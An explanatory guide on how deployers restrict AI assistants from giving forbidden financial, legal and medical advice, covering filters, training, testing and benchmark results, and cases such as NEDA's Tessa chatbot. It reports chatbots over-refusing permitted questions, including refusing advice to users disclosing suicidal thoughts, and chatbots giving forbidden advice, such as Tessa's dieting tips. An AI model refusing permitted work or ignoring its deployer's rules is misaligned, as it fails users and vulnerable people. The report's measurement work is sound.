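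A second model adds a delay to every message. Uber wanted each check to take less than about a tenth of a second, and models reached through OpenAI's and Anthropic's services were not consistently that fast, so it ran an open model on its own machines. The smallest model tested was the fastest, but it approved only 49% to 67% of permitted messages, while the model Uber chose approved at least 99%. A bank whose assistant already takes several seconds to reply can probably use a slower, more thorough check.

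### What a commercial filter lets the deployer write

Many deployers will buy a filter rather than build one. AWS currently allows up to 30 denied topics, according to its documentation. Each has a name, a definition of at most 200 characters and up to five sample phrases of at most 100 characters each. AWS also tells deployers not to write exceptions or negative definitions, so a bank should not define a topic as "investment advice, except published charges".

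The bank has to make the definition itself narrower than AWS's sample definition, which also covers inquiries. It could be "Recommendations on whether a particular person should buy, sell, keep or switch an investment." The sample phrases could then include "Should I move my pension into this fund?" and leave out general questions about stocks and bonds. The narrower definition may let more forbidden questions through, so the bank would have to test both versions.

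The deployer can set the filter to check for a topic in questions, answers or both. It can also set the filter to report what it detects without blocking anything, which lets a bank test a new definition on real traffic for a few weeks and see what the filter would have blocked. Uber tests new rules the same way before enforcing them.

### Ready-made filters and professional rules

Filters that come with their own list of hazards need even less work, but they can fail badly on professional subjects. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of these filters in eight fields, including law and finance. One part of the test used requests generated to break or follow rules drawn from the American Bar Association's guidance on lawyers' use of AI. The table shows some of the results.

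| Filter | Violations caught | Permitted requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 (Meta) | 2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 83% | 89% |
| Bedrock (Amazon) | 30% | 11% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 55% | 1% |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 70% | 14% |

Llama Guard 1 produced no false alarms because it flagged almost nothing. It catches about one in 50 questions that break the rules, which leaves the deployer almost as exposed as having no filter.

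Llama Guard 2 catches about 42 of the 50 forbidden requests, but it also blocks about 847 of the 950 permitted ones. Because it flags permitted requests slightly more often than forbidden ones, a flag is, if anything, weak evidence that a request is permitted. Blocking 89% of all messages at random would catch more violations with the same number of false alarms. Changing the cut-off would not obviously help either filter, because neither separates forbidden requests from permitted ones.

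The difference between the two versions may come from their hazard lists. Meta's list for Llama Guard 2 includes specialized advice and its list for the first version does not, so the newer filter may have flagged requests just because they concerned the law. Two later versions flagged around 60% of the permitted requests.

The "violations" in this test were requests to misuse AI in legal work, for instance to forge evidence or coach a witness to lie, rather than requests for legal advice. The recall figures are therefore weak evidence of how often these filters would stop an assistant from telling a tenant to appeal. The false alarms are more relevant, because a housing charity's users also ask lawful questions about legal matters. Of the filters in the table that catch a meaningful share of violations, WildGuard would turn away the fewest of those users, but the charity would still need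 something else to enforce its own rules.

### Judging requests against an organization's own rules

A model that reads the deployer's policy should avoid this mismatch because nobody has to guess the rules, but it still has to apply them correctly. In *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) wrote nine rules for an imaginary technology company, mostly about privacy and security, and 225 user requests. Many of the permitted requests used the same words as the rules or were close to them in meaning. Six open models had to decide whether each request complied and, if not, which rule it broke.

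The best result was 55.11% fully correct, from a model with 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A program that approved every request would have scored only about two points lower, because about 53% of the requests were permitted.

Models with similar overall scores can also fail in opposite ways. By the paper's figures, the best model flagged about 92% of the violations, though often under the wrong rule, and about 46% of the permitted requests. A much smaller model, using a more elaborate series of prompts, had almost the same score (53.33%) but flagged only about 30% of the violations and 19% of the permitted requests. A bank that compared only their accuracy would not see that the first model would refuse many permitted requests and the second would let most violations through.

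Even the strongest models do poorly once a policy becomes complicated. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 invented conversations in ten fields, including specialized advice. Each conversation came with a written policy in three versions. The simplest had about 16 rules, the next added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest also rewrote everything in made-up terminology. The model had to name every rule that the conversation broke. GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases with the simplest policies, 35.3% with exceptions and 12.9% with new terminology.

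A conversation in this test broke about six rules on average, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. A bank's filter only has to decide whether to block a reply, so it would make the right decision more often than these figures suggest. Models newer than GPT-5.5 may also do better. The effect of exceptions is still a concern because rules on advice contain many.

Models often made errors by matching a phrase in the conversation without checking who had said it or whether the sentence denied it. A filter with this weakness might block "I can't tell you whether to move your pension" because it mentions moving a pension. Models also applied exceptions when one phrase fitted but other facts ruled the exception out.

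Shorter policies may help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, a model built to apply policies written by the deployer, identified the exact set of broken rules in only 2.0% of cases when given a whole policy with exceptions. That rose to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time, with the related rules already picked out for it. With this approach, the deployer would have to run many checks instead of one.

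### Filters on the answer

A filter on the user's question runs before the model answers, so it can only predict whether the answer will contain advice. "Should I move my pension into this fund?" can lead to a list of charges or to a recommendation, and the question alone doesn't show which. Nor can the filter catch a forbidden answer to a harmless question, as when a customer asks what the fund charges and the assistant adds that the fund would be a good choice at the customer's age.

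Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, blame over-refusal mainly on filters that look only at the question. Such filters treat a risky question as if the model will answer it harmfully, although the model might have declined or given a safe answer. Li and Zhan trained a filter on a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer would be harmful. This greatly reduced over-refusal while catching about as much harmful content as other filters. But they studied harmful content in models that handle both images and text, not professional advice. A bank that rents its model over the internet usually can't see the internal activity, so it would have to check the finished text.

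Filtering replies causes some delay, and the assistant cannot show its reply word by word if the filter needs to read all of it first. The bank also pays for replies that it then throws away. If the filter replaces a whole reply because of one sentence, the customer also loses the permitted part. The bank could instead send the reply back to the model with an instruction to remove the recommendation, then check it again.

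The filter needs the question and the earlier conversation as well as the answer. "Yes, I would" is recognizable as financial advice only alongside the customer's question. A filter tested on questions also may not work on answers. On the American Bar Association rules, Granite Guardian 3B caught 70% of violations when given only the request, but 3% when given the exchange with the model's reply. WildGuard caught about 55% in both cases. Many of the replies may have been harmless, in which case Granite Guardian was right to pass them, but a deployer would have to read a sample to find out.

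An answer filter that checks only for forbidden content will pass a flat refusal, because a refusal contains no advice. Catching over-refusal takes a separate check that the reply includes the required content.

### What happens when filters are stacked

If any filter can block a message on its own, adding another after one misses something can catch more forbidden questions, but it can also block more permitted ones.

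Suppose two filters each catch 80% of forbidden questions and wrongly block 5% of permitted ones, and their errors are independent. Together they have

recall = 1 − (0.20 × 0.20) = 96%

false positive rate = 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75%.

In a month with 50 forbidden and 950 permitted questions, the second filter raises the number of forbidden questions the bank catches from 40 to 48, but it also raises the number of permitted questions it wrongly refuses from about 48 to about 93.

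Whether the second filter is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents. If a harmful answer is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, the 45 extra refusals are as bad as 2.25 harmful answers. The second filter is then worthwhile only if more than about 28% of the eight extra answers it blocks would have done harm. A bank that would break the law by answering may accept the extra refusals anyway, but it should know how many to expect.

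Real filters make correlated errors. Two filters that both react to the word "pension" will tend to block the same permitted questions and miss the same forbidden ones, so adding the second catches fewer extra forbidden questions, and blocks fewer extra permitted ones, than it would if their errors were independent. Uber saw a similar trade-off when it gave its second model a forbidden list as well as the permitted one. Overall recall rose from 95.3% to 98.0%, and the share of permitted messages blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%.

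Errors from separate checks for each rule add up in the same way. If nine independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of permitted requests, together they flag 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. In Cisneros-Velarde's test, the largest model flagged about 46% of permitted requests when it read all nine rules at once and about 59% when it checked them one by one. With separate checks, its share of fully correct answers fell from 55% to 28%.

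A bank can reverse the effect by blocking only when both filters agree. In the two-filter example, the false positive rate would fall to 0.25%, but recall would fall to 64%. A bank can also use a cheap filter to flag suspicious questions and a slower, more accurate model to decide which of them to block. This saves money, but the cheap filter has to flag even mildly suspicious questions, because the slower model checks only the ones it flags.

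### Training the model to stay on topic

Training changes the model itself, so that it declines certain questions without a separate filter. NVIDIA's CantTalkAboutThis data, from 2024, shows how this works. Sreedhar and colleagues had language models write most of it:

1. For each of nine fields, including health, banking and law, a model wrote 60 scenarios, such as helping a user book a flight.
2. It wrote instructions for each scenario, saying what the assistant could and could not discuss.
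3. It wrote two conversations per scenario that kept to the instructions, 1,080 in all.
4. For each conversation, it wrote five "distractors", which are user messages that try to change the subject. In the flight scenario, the user asks how to get a pilot's licence.
5. The researchers put each distractor into its conversation and followed it with a fixed sentence of refusal.

The banking conversations were kept out of the training data and used as the test. Training raised the share of distractors that NVIDIA's model declined from 23% to 99%, and cut the share of on-topic messages it wrongly declined from 2.5% to 0.2%. Since this data had no banking examples, the model seems to have learned to follow instructions about scope in general. A deployer could then change the rules in the system prompt without retraining the model.

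The distractors were too easy. When two experts wrote harder ones for 20 of the banking conversations, every model did worse, though the trained models lost only a little and stayed well ahead of the general-purpose ones. The scoring also searched for phrases such as "I am sorry", so a reply that apologized and then answered would have counted as a success.

The fixed refusal is a bigger problem for advice. A model that learns to answer every forbidden question with the same sentence will give the flat refusal that customers in Zheng and colleagues' study liked least. A bank would have to train the model on good partial answers instead, and include many permitted questions that sound forbidden, because a model trained mostly on refusals will probably refuse permitted questions too.

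Training also costs more than the other methods. The bank needs a model it is allowed to train, people to check the examples, and a new round of tests after each training run. If it trains specific rules into the model, it has to repeat this work when the rules change, for example if the bank gets permission to offer targeted support. Most deployers should therefore try instructions and filters first.

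### Removing free conversation

A deployer can also avoid the problem by not letting the model write freely. According to Olson (2025), in *AI's Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot*, some companies have begun to abandon chatbots because they worry about liability and losing control.

One replacement is a menu with options such as "Fund charges" and "Speak to an adviser". Customers can't ask for a recommendation because there is nowhere to type. Another is a set of answers approved by the bank's lawyers. The customer types a question, and the software finds the closest approved answer and shows it word for word. The model may help find the answer but doesn't write any of it.

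These designs make under-refusal rare. If a customer asks "Should I buy this fund?" and the software picks an approved page that rates the fund as excellent value, the bank may still have given advice. The main drawback is that customers get no answer to questions nobody foresaw. The bank also has to write every answer and keep it up to date. For a small set of common questions, such as what each fund charges, this may be cheaper than testing a chatbot.

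Handing the customer to a member of staff lets the conversation continue without the model handling the difficult part. NatWest combines this with most of the other methods. Its assistant asks about the suspicious payment, decides whether the case looks like fraud, a scam or a dispute, and sends it to the right team. Amazon's filters screen messages for harmful content and manipulation. The bank's own filters block requests about products the assistant isn't authorized to discuss, as well as messages that are not in English, so a customer who can only report a fraud in Polish needs another way to reach the bank. A separate filter checks the assistant's answers.

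Another component checks for signs that a person should take over, such as a customer who seems vulnerable or wants to end the chat. In tests with set trigger phrases, its recall and precision were both above 90%, but real customers may signal distress less clearly. Precision, the share of handovers that were necessary, matters because needless handovers take up staff time, and a bank with too few staff may respond by making handovers harder to get. Atreya and colleagues also report that the filters were highly accurate on hate speech, manipulation and invented facts. They give no figure for requests for advice, so another bank that copied the design would have to measure that itself.

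## Measuring wrong refusals and wrong answers

After building the restriction, the bank has to measure how often the assistant refuses questions it should answer and how often it gives advice it should withhold.

### From error rates to mistaken refusals

Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 questions in a month, 300 of which call for forbidden advice, and the restriction has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

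| | Permitted questions (9,700) | Forbidden questions (300) |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant answers** | 9,215 | 30 |
| **The assistant declines** | 485 | 270 |

The assistant declines 755 questions in all, and 485 of those refusals, or 64%, are wrong. Permitted questions outnumber forbidden ones by about 32 to one, so even a low error rate among them produces more refusals than the forbidden questions do. If b is the share of questions that are forbidden, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

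share of refusals that are wrong = f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + rb].

Perfect recall would barely change the result, because 485 of 785 refusals (62%) would still be wrong. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% instead would lower that share to 26%.

This problem doesn't show up in a test with equal numbers of permitted and forbidden questions. With 500 of each, the same restriction would decline 450 forbidden questions and 25 permitted ones, so only about 5% of its refusals would be wrong. The bank should therefore measure the refusal rate for each type of question separately, then apply both rates to the mix of questions its customers ask. It can estimate that mix by having staff label a random sample of customer questions, taken from call-centre records if the assistant has not launched yet.

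After launch, over-refusals are much easier to find than under-refusals. In the example, a reviewer who reads 100 refusals will find about 64 mistakes. The 30 answers that broke the rules are among 9,245 replies, so a reviewer who reads 300 of those replies at random should expect to find only about one. To measure under-refusal, the bank needs a prepared set of forbidden questions.

### How many questions a test needs

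Suppose the bank asks the assistant 300 forbidden questions and it declines every one. The true failure rate could still be close to 1%, because an assistant that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of declining all 300. As a rule of thumb, after n tests with no failures, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Thirty questions with no failures therefore rule out only failure rates above about 10%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 questions with no failures.

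A test that does find failures also gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Fifteen failures in 300 questions is a rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. The bank needs roughly 1,500 questions for each version to tell whether a new system prompt has cut failures from 5% to 3%, or somewhat fewer if it asks both versions the same questions.

These figures assume that the test questions are independent and resemble what customers ask. Thirty questions in ten wordings each provide far less evidence than 300 separate questions, because an assistant that misunderstands one wording will often misunderstand the other nine. The test also needs enough forbidden questions. If the bank draws 300 questions from its ordinary traffic, only about nine will be forbidden, and a perfect score on those nine is almost no evidence about under-refusal.

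### Preparing and grading the test

A bank could run the test like this:

1. Collect permitted questions, permitted questions that sound forbidden, forbidden questions, and mixed questions such as "What does this fund charge, and should I move my pension into it?"
2. Write a handling contract for each question.
3. Put the questions through the finished assistant, with its filters switched on, and place some of them in the middle of longer conversations.
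4. Have a language model grade the replies against the contracts, and have people regrade a random sample of both the passes and the failures.
5. Report each kind of question separately, because an average over all of them depends on how many of each kind the tester happened to write.

An assistant's first reply is often its most careful, so tests that ask only one question miss later failures. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested longer conversations, using scripted users who mentioned suicidal thoughts and kept turning down the chatbot's suggestions to seek help. In 1,852 of 2,550 conversations, the chatbot gave a reply with no such suggestion before the user had declined ten times.

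Some users will try to trick the assistant. A deployer should test for that separately, because a restriction that works with ordinary customers may fail against these users.

### COPAL's test of rules that apply together

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues published the results of COPAL, their system for testing whether a chatbot can follow several of an organization's rules in one reply. They generated descriptions of 30 companies, each in a different industry, with 882 rules in total. They looked for rules that a single request could plausibly trigger together, and had GPT-5.5 write questions around those combinations. This produced 900 questions, 30 for each company, nearly all involving two or three rules. Nine models played each company's chatbot, with the company's rules in the system prompt, and Gemini 3 Flash graded the 8,100 replies against handling contracts.

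The questions followed four patterns. The table gives an example of each for a bank, and the error rate averaged over the nine models.

| Pattern | What the chatbot must do | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope restriction | Answer one part and leave out another | State a fund's charges without recommending it | 28% |
| Prerequisite gating | Obtain something first, then answer | Confirm who the customer is before discussing their pension | 41% |
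| Selective disclosure | Give some details and withhold others | Give the date of a payment but not the recipient's account number | 34% |
| Workflow transfer | Stop and pass the case on | Send a suspected scam to the fraud team | 34% |

The nine models got 33.1% of the replies wrong. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate, at 15.89%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the highest, at 49.33%. Prerequisite gating was the hardest pattern for seven of the models. When a question encouraged the chatbot to release information too early, the error rate was 55.2%. Most wrong replies either omitted required content or included prohibited content, but not both.

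The two best scores went to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 also wrote the questions and a Gemini model graded the replies, which could have biased the results, but no model moved by more than one place in the ranking when Claude Opus 4.7 regraded a sample.

The models made far fewer errors when the same rules applied one at a time. Liu and colleagues rewrote the questions so that only one rule applied to each version, then tested five of the models on them. Error rates were between 2.42% and 4.15%, compared with 15.89% to 49.33% for the same five models on the combined questions. Each model failed between 13.56% and 43.33% of the combined questions despite passing every single-rule version of those questions.

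The difficulty seems to come from having to satisfy one rule without breaking another. The number of rules does not explain the difference, since models made errors in only 1.33% of cases when several rules applied to a question but did not affect one another. Length does not explain it either, since the shortest and longest questions had similar error rates. A bank's assistant could therefore state charges correctly and decline to recommend funds when asked about each separately, but fail when a customer asks for both in one message.

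### How far COPAL's error rates apply in real use

The 33.1% comes from questions that Liu and colleagues designed to provoke failures, so it doesn't predict how often a chatbot would fail in ordinary use. They told the question-writing model to make each rule easy to follow by itself but the combination tempting to break. Two chatbot models failed 31.94% of COPAL's questions, but only 4.03% of the questions a model wrote from the same companies' rules without this guidance.

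Their audit of 1,000 real exchanges from one company's chatbots is a better guide to everyday performance. They found errors in 17.4% of the exchanges, though some of the company's rules were not about advice. Exchanges where several rules applied accounted for 79.3% of the errors.

Liu and colleagues also tested three chatbots that American cities offer to the public, with 30 questions each. Tampa's got 13 wrong, Denver's 15 and Seabrook's 16, or 44 out of 90. With so few questions, the differences between the cities could easily be due to chance. The researchers also had to work out each city's rules from published material, so they may have marked as wrong some replies that followed an internal instruction. These questions, too, were deliberately difficult, but residents were already using the chatbots that failed them.

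### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Gemini 3 Flash, the automatic judge, was too lenient. People graded 200 of the replies and found 115 failures. The judge had caught 80 of these, or 69.6%, and had wrongly failed four of the 85 good replies, or 4.7%. If t is the true failure rate, the judge should report

0.696t + 0.047(1 − t).

Setting this equal to the reported 0.331 gives

t = (0.331 − 0.047) ÷ (0.696 − 0.047) ≈ 0.44.

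So the models probably failed about 44% of the questions rather than 33%.

Results from other judges support a similar figure. Liu and colleagues had four more models regrade the replies to 300 of the questions. The last column of the table shows each judge's result after the same correction, based on that judge's own grades for the 200 human-graded replies.

| Judge | Failure rate it reported | Corrected rate |
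|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 54% |

The reported rates range from 33% to 70%, but four of the five corrected rates lie within about three percentage points of each other. GPT-5.5 reported such a high rate because it marked 38 of the 85 good replies as failures, in addition to catching every real failure.

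But all five corrections rely on the same 200 human grades, so anything unusual about that sample affects them all. Its small size alone leaves a range of roughly 37% to 51% around the 44% estimate. The sample also seems to have been harder than the full test, because the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, failed 42% of the replies in the sample but only 33% in the full test. Human graders failed 35 of the 116 replies the judge had passed, and applying that proportion to the full test gives a failure rate of about 52%. The true rate is very likely above 33%, but 44% is only a rough estimate.

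The correction also doesn't work for easier questions. The judge reported errors in 2.98% of replies to the single-rule versions, and correcting that figure gives a failure rate below zero, so the judge must have had a lower false-alarm rate on those questions than on the hard ones. A bank that uses an automatic judge should therefore have people grade a few hundred of its own assistant's replies and calculate the judge's error rates from those.

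### Why Compass found nearly the opposite

*Compass*, published in January 2026, seems to contradict COPAL. Choi and colleagues found that models handled permitted requests well and enforced prohibitions badly. They wrote and checked 5,920 questions for their eight invented organizations. The table shows the share of questions that each of seven models handled correctly, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

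| Kind of question | All eight organizations | Bank | Health provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 98–100% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Permitted, but sounds forbidden | 80–97% | 74–96% | 79–98% |
| Forbidden | 13–40% | 14–34% | 2–47% |
| Forbidden, in disguise | 3–20% | 1–22% | 0–23% |

The paper's abstract attributes the 13–40% range to "adversarial" questions, but its tables show that it is for plain ones. Scores were even lower for the disguised questions, which hid the request in a hypothetical case or a long story.

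*Compass*'s failure rates of 60% to 87% on plain prohibitions are hard to reconcile with COPAL's single-rule error rates of 2% to 4%, since many of COPAL's rules are also prohibitions. Part of the difference probably comes from the scoring. *Compass* fails any reply to a forbidden question that does not openly refuse, even if the reply only states a fund's charges and risks. COPAL passes that reply if the contract requires the charges and risks and forbids a recommendation.

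Although the scoring is strict, Choi and colleagues classed most failed replies to the disguised questions as giving forbidden help. Open models usually gave it outright (80–83% of their failures), while commercial models usually declined first and then gave it. The analysis did not cover the plain forbidden questions, so for those the table shows how rarely models openly refused, but not how often they gave forbidden advice. A bank that wants an open refusal can require one in the contract.

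The good results for permitted questions also need qualifying, because Choi and colleagues removed from *Compass* any permitted question that touched on a prohibition. The models therefore never had to answer one part of a message and decline another. Liu and colleagues' audit of real exchanges shows that customers do not keep permitted and prohibited questions separate. COPAL concentrates on mixed questions, and most of the failures it records occur on them.

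The two tests also used different models. Choi and colleagues tested models from 2025 and ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may help explain why it scored lowest on plain forbidden questions. Their automatic judge agreed with a human expert on 95.4% of replies, compared with 80.5% for COPAL's judge. However, the expert checked only replies from the city government's chatbot, and recognizing a refusal is easier than checking a contract.

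*Compass* is still useful for showing the drawbacks of strictness. When Choi and colleagues put a small filter in front of five of the models, correct handling of plain forbidden questions rose to about 97%, but correct handling of permitted questions that sounded forbidden fell to between 35% and 38%.

### Questions about suicide, by level of risk

A mental health service has to answer some questions about suicide and decline others, so it needs an assistant that responds to a question's risk and not just its subject. In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, tested whether chatbots do this. Thirteen clinicians had rated 30 questions on a five-step scale of how risky a direct answer would be, from questions about national statistics at the bottom to questions about making an attempt more lethal at the top. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini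 each question 100 times and collected 9,000 replies, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*.

The chatbots did well at both ends of the scale. ChatGPT and Claude answered every very-low-risk question directly, and none of the three directly answered a very-high-risk one. HealthDay's *chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reported that they hardly distinguished the levels in between. They were about as likely to directly answer low-, medium- and high-risk questions as very-low-risk ones. Gemini was much more reluctant than the others, with odds of a direct answer less than a tenth of ChatGPT's.

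The chatbots in that study were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old. In March 2026, some of the same researchers repeated the test with newer models and added Grok and Llama. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the chatbots the public uses with the same models reached through an API, the connection developers use to build their own products. The table gives the share of direct answers across all five chatbots.

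| Risk of answering directly | Public chatbot | API |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99% | 100% |
| Low | 98% | 100% |
| Medium | 71% | 87% |
| High | 48% | 80% |
| Very high | 5% | 25% |

On average, the newer models do respond to intermediate levels of risk. But deployers normally use a model through the API, where the same model was usually much less cautious. Gemini was an exception, and answered directly slightly more often in its public version. The researchers gave the models no system prompt in the API test, so a clinic that writes its own instructions would probably get results between the two columns. A deployer should test its own product, because good behaviour in ChatGPT is weak evidence that an assistant built on the same model will behave well.

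Sometimes a direct answer is appropriate and withholding it is unsafe. Two of the medium-risk questions asked for advice about suicidal thoughts, and a direct answer to such questions usually names a crisis line and urges the person to talk to someone. Grok answered these questions directly all 200 times through the API, but its public version never did. An indirect reply might still mention a source of help, but refusing to advise someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts is one of the most serious over-refusals an assistant can make.

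The study also shows why repeating questions is a poor substitute for asking different ones. It collected 3,000 API replies to only six very-high-risk questions, and all 743 direct answers (25%) were to three of them. With six other questions, that percentage could have been quite different.

*Beyond Simulations* put the same 30 questions to Ash, a dedicated mental health chatbot. Ash gave direct answers 11% of the time, compared with 54% to 68% for three versions of GPT-5. It never directly answered 20 of the questions, including all the high-risk ones. Clinicians had rated only 11 of the 30 as high or very high risk, so at least nine of those 20 were medium risk or lower. Ash's makers may have wanted this, but a health service considering such a chatbot should check which lower-risk questions it avoids.

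### Refusals of medical questions

General-purpose models now refuse very few ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) measured how often models outright refused open medical questions in nine languages. Gemini 3 Flash refused none, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and the older GPT-4o refused 0.44%. GPT-4o refused 1.5% of questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu but none in English, so a service with users in several languages should test each language. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of 610 conversations about mental health, 18 of 20 models refused none. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly about psychiatric medicines or patient care, and Claude Fable 5 refused three.

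*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused questions in five of eight medical and biological tests, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. In two of the tests, the refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as anatomy and how drugs act on receptors. In a test on rare diseases, the model refused nearly every case of inherited metabolic disease but answered many about autoimmune disease. Exam questions on anatomy do not ask for personal medical advice, so the cause was probably a safeguard against some other danger. The refusals would still limit the model's usefulness to a hospital that wants an assistant to help its doctors with rare diseases.

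One model can therefore refuse 0.5% of one set of health questions and 99.4% of another. A vendor's single over-refusal rate is of little use to a clinic unless the vendor tested the model on questions like those the clinic's patients and staff will ask.

Low refusal rates also mean that a model won't enforce a restriction by default. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models medical questions with false evidence about treatments. Another model checked 1,600 of the replies and found no refusals, even to potentially hazardous questions. By the 3/n rule, the true refusal rate on such questions is probably below 0.2%. The required answer format may have encouraged the models to answer.

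The definition of a refusal also affects these rates. *HealMed* counted a reply as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no substantive information. That count would miss an over-refusal in which the assistant responds to a question about side effects by explaining only why it's important to see a doctor. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* used a wider definition that included replies giving only general safety advice. A handling contract that requires the list of side effects would catch any reply that omits it.

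### Refusals and referrals in law

In law, a few words of context can greatly change how often a model refuses. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four small models of the kind a court might run on its own computers to keep cases confidential. The models received 1,652 passages of facts, in three languages, from 200 judgments of Switzerland's supreme court. Llama 3.1 refused 19.0% of the passages with no preface and 40.3% with a short preface that mentioned the supreme court. In English, the rate rose from 18.8% to 69.0%.

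Adding such a preface made Llama 3.1 refuse more often, and to a lesser extent the Swiss model Apertus, though it was presumably meant to reassure the model that the work is legitimate. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing with or without it. Because the study concerns criminal law, the models may have been reacting to descriptions of crimes rather than enforcing a rule against legal advice. Whatever the cause, a court's staff would have to do the refused work by hand, though they could avoid most of the refusals by choosing another model or testing the prompt without the preface.

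The best recent figures on the public's legal questions measure referrals, not refusals. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) found that 81.0% of replies from 23 models told the user to consult a lawyer or legal aid organization. The rate was 96.0% for Gemma 2-2B, a small older model, and 38.8% for the OpenAI model that gave the fewest referrals. The paper concludes that newer models refer people less often, but the trend was weak enough to be due to chance.

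The decline within a conversation was much clearer. Referrals became less frequent between the first reply and the second in 22 of the 23 models, typically by about 13 percentage points. A tenant who has already read "talk to a lawyer" may not need to read it again. But if the tenant's second question is about what to file, a housing charity will want a referral in that reply and should write its contract to require one.

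### What the figures mean for a bank

Fewer measurements have been published for finance. *Compass* provides some of them, using an invented bank. The seven models mishandled between 4% and 26% of the bank's permitted questions that sounded forbidden. They made almost no errors on its plain permitted questions, but there were only 35 of those, so a model with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of about 8%.

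If one in ten of the 9,700 permitted questions in the monthly example sounded forbidden, the assistant would mishandle about 40 to 250 of those 970 questions at the rates in *Compass*. Some of these errors would be over-refusals and others would be answers that broke a different rule. The *Compass* questions were deliberately misleading, so real customers' questions might cause fewer errors. The bank can replace these guesses with its own figures by labelling a sample of real questions, counting how many sound forbidden but are not, and testing the assistant on those.

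## Failures in deployed banking, health and public-service assistants

A bank cannot be sure from testing how its assistant will behave once customers depend on it and the vendor starts updating it. After launch, a restriction can fail because the rule is wrong or because the software does not enforce it. The reply may be inaccurate or leave the user stuck, and the people in charge may not notice. The cases below include all of these failures, often several at once.

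### Tessa's diet advice

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. Researchers designed it with NEDA's funding, and the company Cass ran it. Tessa could originally send only replies that people had written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the design team, said the team limited it this way because "A.I. isn't ready for this population", according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reported that 700 women had taken part in a randomized trial of Tessa.

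In 2022, Cass added a feature that let Tessa generate new answers. The researchers had studied only the version with fixed replies, so their results no longer covered the chatbot that people were using.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its suggestions included resources for "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more detail, Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, got similar replies.

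The same advice might appear in a leaflet on dieting, so a filter that looks for personalized medical advice could easily miss it. Maxwell said the advice might sound harmless to most people, but that a focus on weight loss fuels an eating disorder. A service for people with eating disorders therefore has to forbid general information that another health service would allow. NEDA's policy correctly prohibited this content, but the deployed chatbot had stopped enforcing it.

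NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots. Cass and NEDA apologized but disagreed about the cause. Michiel Rauws, who runs Cass, said NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. NEDA said that it would not have approved the change and that nobody had told it about the upgrade, in which case it could not have tested it. In a statement to Cheddar for *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*, NEDA said the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming".

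There had been earlier warnings about Tessa. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders organization sent in screenshots of Tessa telling her to choose "healthy" snacks over chips. That wording soon disappeared. Rauws said it came from the prewritten script, which Fitzsimmons-Craft denied. Rauws also said that in early 2023 NEDA reported an answer from the new feature and Cass dealt with it, though NEDA's chief executive did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, NEDA had seen the new feature break its rules months before Maxwell did. Each complaint was a reason to check what else Tessa could say, but Cass and NEDA seem to have treated it as one bad answer to remove.

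Nobody outside the two organizations can tell how many of Tessa's roughly 2,500 users received such advice, as Maxwell pointed out in a post that Gizmodo reported. NEDA was closing its telephone helpline at the time, so those users had fewer people to turn to.

### Bank customers stuck in loops

*Chatbots in consumer finance*, published in 2023 by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which collects complaints about financial companies, is the best-known public account of bank chatbots that fail to help. The ten largest American commercial banks all used chatbots for customer service at the time, and about 37% of the population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. Many of these chatbots followed menus or looked for keywords, so they could handle only the requests their designers had foreseen.

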